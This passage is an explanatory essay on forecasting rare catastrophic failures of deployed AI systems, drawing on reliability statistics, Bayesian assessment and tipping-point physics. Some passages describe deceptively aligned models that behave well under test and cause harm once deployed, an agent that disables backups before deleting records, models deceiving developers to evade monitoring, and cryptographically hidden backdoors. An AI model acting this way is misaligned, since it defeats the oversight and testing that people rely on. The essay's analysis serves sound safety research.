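# Forecasting rare catastrophic failures of deployed AI systems that show no precursors

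## What counts as a rare catastrophic failure without precursors

Developers test an AI system before release and use the results to estimate how often it will fail after release. This works for common failures but works badly for a failure so rare that it never occurs in testing, and even worse if nothing in the system's behaviour gives warning beforehand. If the failure would also do very great harm, its probability matters a great deal, but there is almost no data for estimating it.

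For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the difficulty begins with scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions every day. ChatGPT alone received 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and that count excludes business and education plans. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 1.2 billion in December 2026, the latter figure coming from Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Even at the June 2025 volume, one day of use is 2.6 million times as large as a test of 1,000 queries.

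A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that every query has the same small probability p of producing a harmful answer, and that the queries do not affect one another. One query passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n queries in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (p = 10^-6), the chance of at least one harmful answer is 0.1% over 1,000 queries, 63% over a million, and more than 99.99% over ten million. A tester who runs 1,000 queries will therefore almost certainly see no harmful answers from a system that would produce about 2,600 a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume.

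Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work through the same example for a million queries in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and get 1 instead of 63%. The 1 is the expected number of harmful answers, n × p, which is close to the probability of at least one harmful answer only when it is well below 1. If the expected number is one a day, there are no harmful answers on 37% of days, exactly one on another 37%, and two or more on the remaining 26%.

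### Rare, catastrophic, in deployment

Whether a failure is rare depends on the number of tries. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will occur many times in a day of ChatGPT use. Failures are hard to forecast when their expected count is far below one in testing but not negligible in deployment. What counts as negligible depends on the severity of the harm. For the gravest harms, an expected count of 0.01 over a system's lifetime may be too high.

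A catastrophic failure is one whose harm is so large that a single occurrence is unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Neither definition specifies an amount of harm, which a law needs. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A medical model that killed sixty patients through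 wrong drug doses would seem not to qualify, although most people would call the result a catastrophe.

The number is a policy choice. A California Assembly committee analysed an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold at more than 100 people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses no number. According to a summary by the trade association techUK, the OECD defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. By that standard, the same damage could be a disaster in a small town but not in a large city.

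A deployment failure happens while people are using the system for its purpose, rather than developing or testing it. The California statute similarly defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, excluding access mainly for development or evaluation. Developers can blur this boundary by using unreleased models inside the company. The statute covers internal use separately, requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from it.

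### Why one input can give different outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a function that maps a string of words to a probability distribution over possible next words. More exactly, the distribution is over tokens, which are chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. To write an answer, the software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete. An unlikely token near the beginning can change the rest of the answer. Suppose a model, given a dangerous request, opens with the first word of a refusal 999 times in 1,000. In the remaining case it opens with another word, perhaps "Sure", and every later token then continues a text that has begun to comply.

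A developer can remove the randomness from a model's output by having the model always choose the most likely token, a method called greedy sampling. A test run this way shows only one of a very large number of possible outputs.

Testing a model with one answer per request can miss many of the requests it sometimes answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

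An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes accumulate over 10,000 tries just as the model's do. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests through false alarms alone. If the judge errs about equally often on every model, its false alarms cannot exceed roughly one answer in 50,000, because a higher rate would have raised Olmo's share. At that rate, false alarms could account for at most 18% of the requests, so they would not explain most of the Llama result.

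An input's elicitation probability is the probability that an output sampled from the model for that input shows a specified behaviour. Jones and colleagues, who introduced the measure for forecasting, found that many queries have elicitation probabilities below 0.01 but above zero. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all the inputs the system receives, and very different systems can have the same average. For example, a system that fails on every input once in a million tries has the same failure rate in use as one that fails every time on one input in a million and never on the rest. If each is tested with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 answers per input, the first will show about ten failures. The second will almost certainly show none, because the chance that the thousand inputs include the bad one is only 0.1%. Testing ten million different inputs with one answer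 each would probably reveal failures in both.

### Two kinds of precursor

A precursor in time is a signal that appears before a particular failure and indicates that the failure is coming. For example, an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text, might switch off a company's backups before deleting its records. Someone watching the log would then have a few minutes to stop the agent.

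A statistical precursor is a near-failure, a milder failure or a small non-zero failure probability visible in test data. It isn't tied to any particular later failure. For example, a tester who finds one harmful answer among 5,000 samples from Llama-3.1-8B learns that more will come in use, but not when. Some of these events fit the OECD's category of "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as involving actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment.

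A failure can have one kind of precursor and lack the other. A run of 4,999 refusals gives no warning that the next answer will be harmful, because each answer is sampled independently from the same distribution. That failure has a statistical precursor but no precursor in time. The record-deleting agent could be the reverse case. If its failure depends on a combination of programs that no tester ever installed, the test data show no sign of it, but the backups still go off before the records are deleted. Only a failure that lacks both kinds is without precursors in the full sense. Without a precursor in time, no one has the chance to intervene at the last moment, but it may still be possible to estimate how often the failure will happen.

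### Forecasting a rate, predicting a moment

A prediction specifies a particular event and its time, while a forecast gives a probability or a rate over a period. If a system answers a million queries a day and each answer has a 10^-6 probability of being harmful, the forecast is about 365 harmful answers a year, with at least one on 63% of days. Nobody could predict from this which user will receive one, or when.

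Jones and colleagues use both verbs, but their method produces forecasts in this sense. It measures how the largest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries, and uses this to estimate whether a behaviour will appear somewhere in a deployment. They add that even these forecasts cannot be perfect, because the worst query in a given deployment depends on chance.

Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the process. In the example, it covers which of the million queries will fail, and no amount of testing reduces it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the process, here the value of p, and more data can reduce it. The two are easy to confuse when a single probability combines them. Suppose a developer considers p equally likely to be one in a million or one in a billion. The probability of a failure in the first day's million queries is then about 32%.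 This figure averages a system that fails on 63% of days with one that fails on one day in a thousand, and the developer does not know which one it has.

Epistemic uncertainty is deeper when nobody has thought of a failure mode, a distinct way of failing with its own cause and triggering conditions. The calculation then omits the failure, because there is no p to be unsure about. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs or conditions of testing and those of use, can have the same effect. Jones and colleagues treat it separately from the problem of scale. Their forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they note that data from a trial release can only partly satisfy this assumption because it cannot capture how use changes later.

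### Four reasons for a missing precursor

When a test turns up no warning sign, the record alone does not reveal why.

There may be no precursor to find. The system with the concentrated risk comes close to this, because it behaves perfectly on every input but one and fails completely on that one, with no milder failures elsewhere. This is the worst case for a forecaster, and it is nearly impossible to establish, since a search that finds no precursor may have missed one.

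A precursor may exist but be too rare for the test to detect. The Alignment Research Center notes that when the probability of catastrophic behaviour is very low, even billions of samples might contain no instance of it. More testing of the same kind would eventually find one, but the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical.

Precursors may also exist but go unnoticed because nobody looked in the right place. Before release, developers often employ a red team, a group whose job is to find inputs that make the system misbehave. Users may then try inputs the red team never considered, or search for dangerous ones with more resources than it had. Testers can also miss warning signs in the requests they did test. For example, anyone who took a single greedy answer per request from Llama-3.1-8B missed near-failures that repeated sampling of the same requests would have revealed.

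The remaining possibility is that the system behaves differently under test. The Alignment Research Center calls a system "deceptively aligned" if it is malign but pretends to be benign, avoiding catastrophic actions when it suspects it is in training and taking them when they would do real harm. Test data from such a system are biased as well as scarce, so even a thousand more clean results of the same kind should not increase confidence in it. The Center argues, however, that the system will probably sometimes mistake a test for real use, and so should misbehave in tests with some small probability. If that is right, a statistical precursor exists and the problem becomes one of extreme rarity. This seems plausible but may not help much in practice. In the Center's example of an AI that tampers with sensors, detection might come once in a trillion times, which is too rare for any sampling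 to find.

California's reporting rules already cover some precursors. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most types of incident require an actual death, injury or other harm. But developers must also report a model that deceives them in order to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which might in time provide a record of at least one type of precursor.

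As of late 2026, no publicly reported AI failure, including those that developers disclosed that year, has reached either of California's thresholds in a single incident. All direct evidence therefore comes from smaller failures, some of them much smaller. Among other behaviours, Jones and colleagues forecast how readily a model will name household products that give off chlorine gas when mixed. Anyone can look that up, and the California statute expressly excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form. Using such harmless stand-ins assumes that they become more frequent with scale in the same way as the failures people fear, and experiments on the stand-ins alone cannot test that assumption.

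## What failure-free testing can and cannot show

A developer who tests for catastrophic failures will usually find none. That is some evidence of safety, and statisticians and engineers have long studied how strong such evidence is. Much of the best work concerns software for aircraft, nuclear plants and, more recently, driverless cars, and most of it also applies to language models.

### The rule of three

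Suppose a tester runs n trials without a failure. As before, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n if each trial fails independently with the same probability p. A high p makes a clean run very unlikely, so the tester can rule high values out. To find the cut-off at 95% confidence, set the chance of a clean run to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

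A million clean trials give an upper bound of three failures per million. At that rate, a system answering a billion queries a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean trials. Lowering it to 0.01 expected failures over the system's whole lifetime would take a clean test 300 times as large as the deployment. For three years of use, that means 900 years of testing at the same volume.

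The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run this long would be free of failures at most 5% of the time. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) define it this way in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and it is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, because the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) give the example of a system that survives 4,602 demands, which is enough to claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand. Demonstrating a lower failure rate takes far more testing, since a rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials.

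According to the same paper, the example holds only if the tester recognises every failure and each test case is as likely to come up in testing as in real use. If an automated judge misses half the failures at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no bound on that kind, however long it runs.

Trials can easily be less independent than they look. A million answers sampled from 1,000 prompts count as a million trials only if every prompt carries the same risk. If the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, the answers count as only 1,000 trials, and the bound is 0.3% of prompts instead of 0.0003% of answers.

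Failures can also cluster in time, for instance when a user finds a way past a model's safeguards and keeps using it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns, the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If the second is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free trials rises from 3/n to about 30/n. After a million such trials, a system used a billion times a day could still have up to about 30,000 failures a day, in about 3,000 runs.

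### A billionth per hour

American and European civil aviation rules still require catastrophic failures to have a probability of 10^-9 or less per flight hour, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even a system meeting this requirement would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

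Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). At that rate, the average wait for a single failure is 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years. Their example is ten times as strict, with a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. One copy on test would take 1.14 million years on average to fail once, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

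Copies of a language model are much cheaper to run than copies of a flight computer, so testing a language model is limited less by time than by the number of inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testing takes when a test can run inputs faster than real use supplies them. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years of testing, but a system that handles one input a day needs only 16 months. To test on the scale of ChatGPT's use, a developer would have to run the model on as many inputs as its users send and judge every answer.

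Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the test set-up was trustworthy and whether the program that marks the answers was right. They also rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had read into their first paper on the subject, because the reliability a tester can support depends on the system and the money available.

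When failures are fixed as they appear, each fix takes longer to find and improves the system less, because the faults that cause frequent failures come to light first. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach 10^-9 per ten-hour mission, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A failure caused by such a fault comes close to one without precursors, because the fault is present from the first day but a test of any ordinary length would not reveal it.

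A fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is another long run without failures. This seems a bigger problem for language models than for ordinary programs, because retraining a model to remove one behaviour can change its answers to unrelated requests.

Engineers have traditionally reached very low failure rates through redundancy. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, the versions vote on each output, and each version fails once in a million inputs. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are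 harder than others.

Testing cannot show whether versions fail independently when joint failures are very rare. If single versions fail once in 10^5 hours and joint failures occur once in 10^7, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, even though the true rate would be more than 300 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The same caution should apply to an AI monitor watching another AI model, particularly if the two were trained on similar data.

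The original requirement for the software that protects Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how engineers relaxed the requirement to one in 1,000 after a review of the whole plant found that this was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. Later testing supported the weaker figure. An AI developer can relax a model's reliability requirement in the same way only if something other than the model can prevent the harm.

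### Even odds of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance that the next year will be free of failures, which an upper bound on the failure rate does not directly give. They assume the assessor initially knows nothing about the system.

Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour. If failures arrive at random at this rate, the probability of t0 clean hours is e^(−λt0). A flat prior gives every value of λ the same weight before the test. Multiplying the prior by the probability of what happened, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the assessor's new belief about λ, a density of t0 × e^(−λt0). The chance of a further t clean hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that belief, with λ running from zero to infinity:

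∫ t0 e^(−λt0) e^(−λt) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running just as long again. After a year without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another year without failure and a 9% chance of running another ten. The assessor can be 90% confident only that it will not fail in the next 40 days.

Failure-free operation of a chatbot should be measured in queries rather than hours. If use grows almost sixfold in a year, as ChatGPT's did, a failure-free month at the old volume implies only a 15% chance that a month at the new volume will also be failure-free.

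The flat prior can be criticized for giving far more weight to high failure rates than anyone would for a finished product. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, and also consider an assessor with real prior beliefs. In one of their examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failing. Those thousand hours raise the assessor's estimate of that chance by only about four percentage points, from 45.8% to the required 50%.

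A developer's track record does not add much either. Littlewood and Strigini assume no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate. After n successes in n projects, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten model releases without a catastrophe, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh causes one. They think the formula's assumptions are probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from its predecessors in some way that matters.

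### What prior evidence adds

Most of the confidence in a highly reliable system has to come from evidence other than testing, such as its design, formal proofs or the record of similar systems. Bayesian methods can combine this evidence with test results, but they normally require a full prior distribution, which gives a weight to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify such a prior, and the result depends heavily on it when the test data contain no failures.

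Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed, requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is below a certain level. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

Before any testing, a small doubt about a claimed failure probability can make the chance of failure much higher than the claim. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the remaining 1% of belief is that the system fails every time. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show that the chance of failure on the next demand can be as high as x + y − xy, where x is the doubt about the claim and y is the claimed failure probability. Here that is just over 1%, a thousand times the claimed figure. Strigini (2025) gives a milder case,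 in which an assessor assigns 90% of belief to a failure probability of 10^-7 and 10% to 10^-2. The average is still about 10^-3.

Clean operation soon rules out the very bad systems, so the worst case improves with experience. Zhao and colleagues work out how fast. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than ε, the level the designers aimed for, and wants to be 95% confident in a weaker bound p. The least favourable prior puts θ on a system exactly at ε and the rest on one just worse than p, because that is the unacceptable system most likely to pass the test. After n clean trials, confidence in the bound is at least

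θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

If ε is a hundredth of p, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 0.75/p failure-free trials to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs 3/p, the same as under the rule of three, and one who starts at 10% needs 5.2/p. For a bound of one failure a day at a billion queries a day, prior evidence strong enough to justify starting at 90% rather than 50% cuts the test from 3 billion failure-free queries to 750 million. Zhao and colleagues find the same proportional saving in test mileage for driverless cars.

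The 90% is hard to justify. In this example the developer needs grounds other than the test for being 90% confident that the model fails less than once in 10^11 queries. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on the later record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary means. Nobody has confirmed failure rates that low in a population of language models. No amount of failure-free testing supports a bound below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower failure rates.

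Assessments made before operation can also be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

An assessor might instead believe that a failure mode is entirely absent. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* combines beliefs of this sort with evidence about failure probabilities. Take someone who is 90% confident that the failure mode is absent and has no view about its rate if it is present. The same worst-case reasoning gives a minimum chance that further use will be clean:

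| Further use, as a multiple of the clean use so far | Chance of no failure, flat prior | Minimum chance of no failure, 90% confident the failure mode is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 92.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 90.5% |

The prior makes a large difference, but the figures in the last column fall back towards 90% as the deployment grows relative to the test, so in the long run the guarantee is only as good as the assessor's initial confidence. It is also doubtful whether anyone should be 90% confident that a failure mode is absent from a language model. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, sampling gives every possible output some probability, so "absent" can only mean too improbable to matter.

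The first row of the table shows why releasing a system in stages is appealing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights in its lifetime but only about 1,000 before certification. Regulators could settle for confidence in the first six months of a small fleet, then use those months as evidence for the next six. In their 2022 paper, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how long operation can continue before the risk exceeds a chosen level, and how quickly a fleet can grow within that limit. An AI developer could do the same with a small group of users. This keeps early risk low, but the evidence comes from exposing real people to the system. Even if a single catastrophe is unacceptable, an assessor who was wrong about the risk would find out only when one happened.

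Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen as the least favourable for one question can be too optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find a related problem with poor records in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. When logs record that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately conservative use of them can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI incident log that counted harmful answers together with needless refusals would seem to have the same defect.

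### When the system or its use changes

The calculations so far concern one system in one kind of use, but AI developers often change both. Suppose a developer starts with 90% confidence in the design target, tests a model just long enough to reach 95% confidence in a bound, and then updates the model. Zhao and colleagues calculate that all of the failure-free testing counts toward the new version if the developer is certain that the update is no worse. At 99% certainty, the new version needs further failure-free testing about 28% as long as the first round. At 80%, it needs about two and a half times as much testing as the original, even though the original had no earlier test run to build on. The update needs more because the belief that it is probably no worse is weaker than the evidence that supported the original.

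A move to new conditions has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting alone, worst-case confidence in the safety target is 0.844. Adding a thousand clean scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 0.899, and more of them would raise it little further.

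These methods require the assessor to say how the new conditions compare with the old. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could do this for software in general, because there was no measure of how demanding an environment is. A chatbot's users can also change the conditions themselves. Suppose a model always fails on a certain prompt, which accounts for one query in 10^12 during testing. If someone posts the prompt online and it becomes one query in 10,000, failures from it become 100 million times as frequent. The bound given by the rule of three was correct for the old pattern of use but no longer applies.

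### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A long record of failures usually contains many kinds, and a forecaster may want to know how often new kinds will appear. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

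Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 failures of 300 kinds, and 40 of the kinds have occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 40/10,000, or one in 250. This estimate doesn't depend on the total of 300 kinds. The method works because a kind of failure with probability q appears exactly once in n observations with probability nq(1 − q)^(n−1). The expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is therefore the sum of q(1 − q)^(n−1) over all kinds, which is exactly the expected total probability of the kinds still missing after n − 1 observations.

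The estimate assumes independent observations from an unchanging pattern, and it depends on how people sort the failures into kinds. If the developer merges the 40 single cases into ten broader kinds with four cases each, the estimate falls from 0.4% to zero, although the system is the same. The estimate is also zero whenever a test finds no failures, so the tester then has to use the rule of three.

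The calculation does not account for severity. The unseen 0.4% might be all badly formatted tables, or it might include a failure that shuts down a power grid. A very rare failure mode also would not noticeably change the estimate. With 40 single cases, the sampling error is roughly 0.06 percentage points, which is 600,000 times the contribution of a failure mode with a probability of one in a billion.

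### When one loss can outweigh all the others

A record of past losses does contain information about severity, but it may say nothing reliable about the worst case. Measure losses in units of the smallest one, and suppose that the probability of a loss larger than x is

P(X > x) = x^−α, for x of 1 or more

This distribution is heavy-tailed, and the tail gets heavier as α gets smaller. Its mean is 1 plus the integral of x^−α from 1 to infinity. If α is above 1, the mean is α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the integral grows without limit, so the distribution has no finite mean.

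If losses are independent and conditions stay the same, the chance that the next loss is larger than all n before it is 1/(n + 1) for any continuous distribution. How much larger it is likely to be depends on the distribution. For a power-law tail with α = 1, one new record in ten is at least ten times the old one, and with α = 0.5 it is about one in three. An exponential distribution has a thinner tail. After 1,000 losses with an average of 1, the largest would be about 7, and only about one new record in a thousand would be at least double that.

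Real losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, so their mean is always finite, but the average of past losses can still be far below it. Suppose losses range from $1,000 to $100 trillion with α = 0.5. The true average is then about $630 million, while the average of 1,000 past losses would typically be about $3.5 million. An insurer who based premiums on those past losses would typically set them too low by a factor of about 180, because almost all of the true average comes from losses larger than any on record.

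Whether AI losses behave this way is uncertain. The record is short and contains no catastrophe, so it provides little evidence of whether α is above or below 1. Extreme value theory has methods for estimating α from the largest losses in a sample, but the estimate applies to future catastrophes only if they arise in the same way as those losses.

### Failures that no efficient test can find

Under the rule of three, enough testing will reveal any failure that has a fixed probability in use. But Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone can hide a failure so that no feasible amount of testing will find it. In their setting, a company trains a model for a client and builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company change the model's output by slightly altering the input.

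One version of the backdoor relies on digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and behaves exactly like the original if there is none. If forging signatures is as hard as cryptographers believe, even a tester who can query both models cannot find, in any practical amount of time, an input on which they differ. If one string in 2^128 were valid, guessing at a billion strings a day would take about 10^27 years. For some training methods, even a tester who can read all of the model's internal numbers cannot detect the backdoor.

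The proof assumes that someone plants the backdoor on purpose, and it does not show that ordinary training ever produces anything similar. Ordinary users would never enter the signature by accident, so a test with no failures still gives a correct bound on how often the model will fail them by chance. That bound does not cover failures triggered by someone who has the key.

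## Which sudden events in physical systems give warning

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but it does not show whether anything would change shortly before a failure. Scientists have studied that question for decades in lakes, fisheries, climates and geological faults, which can all change abruptly after long periods of calm. Only some of these events have precursors, depending largely on what causes them.

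A system that can remain in either of two states, such as a lake that can be clear or murky, is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. Each valley is one of the states. Small random pushes keep the ball moving near the bottom of its valley. A sudden event is a move across the ridge into the other valley.

### A valley that flattens

The valley holding the ball may slowly disappear. If a fishing fleet takes a little more each year, for example, there may come a point at which the stock can no longer sustain itself and collapses. Mathematicians call such a point a bifurcation. Before it, the ball's distance x from the bottom of the valley approximately follows

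dx = −kx dt + √(2D) dW

Here k measures how sharply the valley curves, and so how strongly it pulls the ball back. The term dW is a random push, and D sets the strength of the pushes. During a short time dt, the pull reduces the average of x² by 2k dt times its current value, while the pushes add 2D dt. The two effects balance when the average of x², which is the variance of the ball's position, equals

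D/k

The effect of any one push fades as e^(−kt). The autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between the ball's positions at two moments a time Δ apart, is therefore

e^(−kΔ)

As the valley flattens, k falls towards zero, and both the variance and the correlation between successive positions rise. If k falls from 1 to 0.1 while the pushes stay the same, the variance increases tenfold, and the correlation between positions one unit of time apart rises from 37% to 90%. The ball moves further from the bottom of the valley and takes longer to return. Physicists call this critical slowing down.

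Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) proposed slower recovery from small disturbances as a general warning sign in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, because every continuous model recovers more slowly as it nears a bifurcation at which a stable state disappears. In many models the slowing starts long before that point. An observer can look for it by disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery, or by watching its natural fluctuations. At the time, the experimental proof came from lasers and neurons, and it was an open question whether systems as complicated as a climate or an ecosystem would do the same.

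Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) point out in *Tipping points* that variance and autocorrelation have to rise together to count as a warning. If autocorrelation rises and variance does not, the pushes must have weakened in exact proportion to k, which would be an odd coincidence. If only variance rises, the more likely explanation is that the pushes have become stronger while the valley has kept its shape.

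Even a genuine signal does not show when the event will happen. Lenton (2011) uses "early warning" for anything from knowing that an event could occur, through judging that it is becoming more likely, to forecasting its timing. Critical slowing down mostly shows that an event is becoming more likely. The system also tends to tip before its current stable state has completely disappeared, because a strong enough disturbance can push it out of a weakened state. The signal can also be hard to detect in a short record. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that the common indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

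### A ball pushed over the ridge

The valley may instead stay the same until an unusual run of pushes carries the ball over the ridge. Since k does not change, the variance and autocorrelation should not rise beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen call this a noise-induced transition.

In 1940 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how often it happens. If the ridge is ΔV higher than the bottom of the valley, and ΔV is several times D, the rate of crossing is approximately

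√(k × k_ridge) / 2π × exp(−ΔV/D)

where k_ridge measures how sharply the top of the ridge curves. The exponential matters most. Ditlevsen and Johnsen simulated a ball in a landscape of height x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge a quarter of a unit high between them. They ran it with noise of strength σ = 0.25 until the ball crossed, and with σ = 0.1, at which it never did. Kramers's formula, with D = σ²/2, shows why:

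| Noise strength σ | ΔV/D | Average wait for a crossing, in units of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 13,000 |
| 0.20 | 12.5 | 1.2 million |
| 0.15 | 22 | 20 billion |
| 0.10 | 50 | 2 × 10^22 |

Calculating a rate from the height of the ridge and the strength of the noise therefore requires very accurate values for both. At σ = 0.25, underestimating the noise by 10% makes the calculated average wait 6.5 times its true value. Estimating the rate from past crossings avoids this problem, but it requires that some crossings have already happened.

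The crossings follow no timetable. After a push, the ball in this example returns to its usual wandering within a few units of time, so nothing about its present position records how long ago it last crossed. If the rate is r, the chance of waiting longer than t is e^(−rt). For a ball that has already waited a time s, the chance of waiting at least t more is

e^(−r(s + t)) / e^(−rs) = e^(−rt)

which does not depend on s. Statisticians call such a waiting time memoryless. A ball that has stayed put for 100,000 units is no more overdue than one that arrived yesterday. The rate can be forecast, but the moment cannot.

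The final climb takes a little time, and a close observer would see the ball going up, but most balls that get halfway up roll back down. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) makes the same point about variance, which increases during any unusually large excursion, whether or not the system then changes state.

### A valley that moves too fast

A change in conditions can also be dangerous because of its speed. Suppose the landscape slides sideways while the valleys and the ridge keep their shape. A ball in the right-hand valley stays there as long as it can roll fast enough to keep up. In the landscape above, its top speed on the slope between valley and ridge is 0.385 units of distance per unit of time, reached where that slope is steepest. If the landscape slides to the right faster than that and keeps going, the ridge overtakes the ball and leaves it in the other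 valley. If the landscape slid just as far but more slowly, the ball could stay in its original valley.

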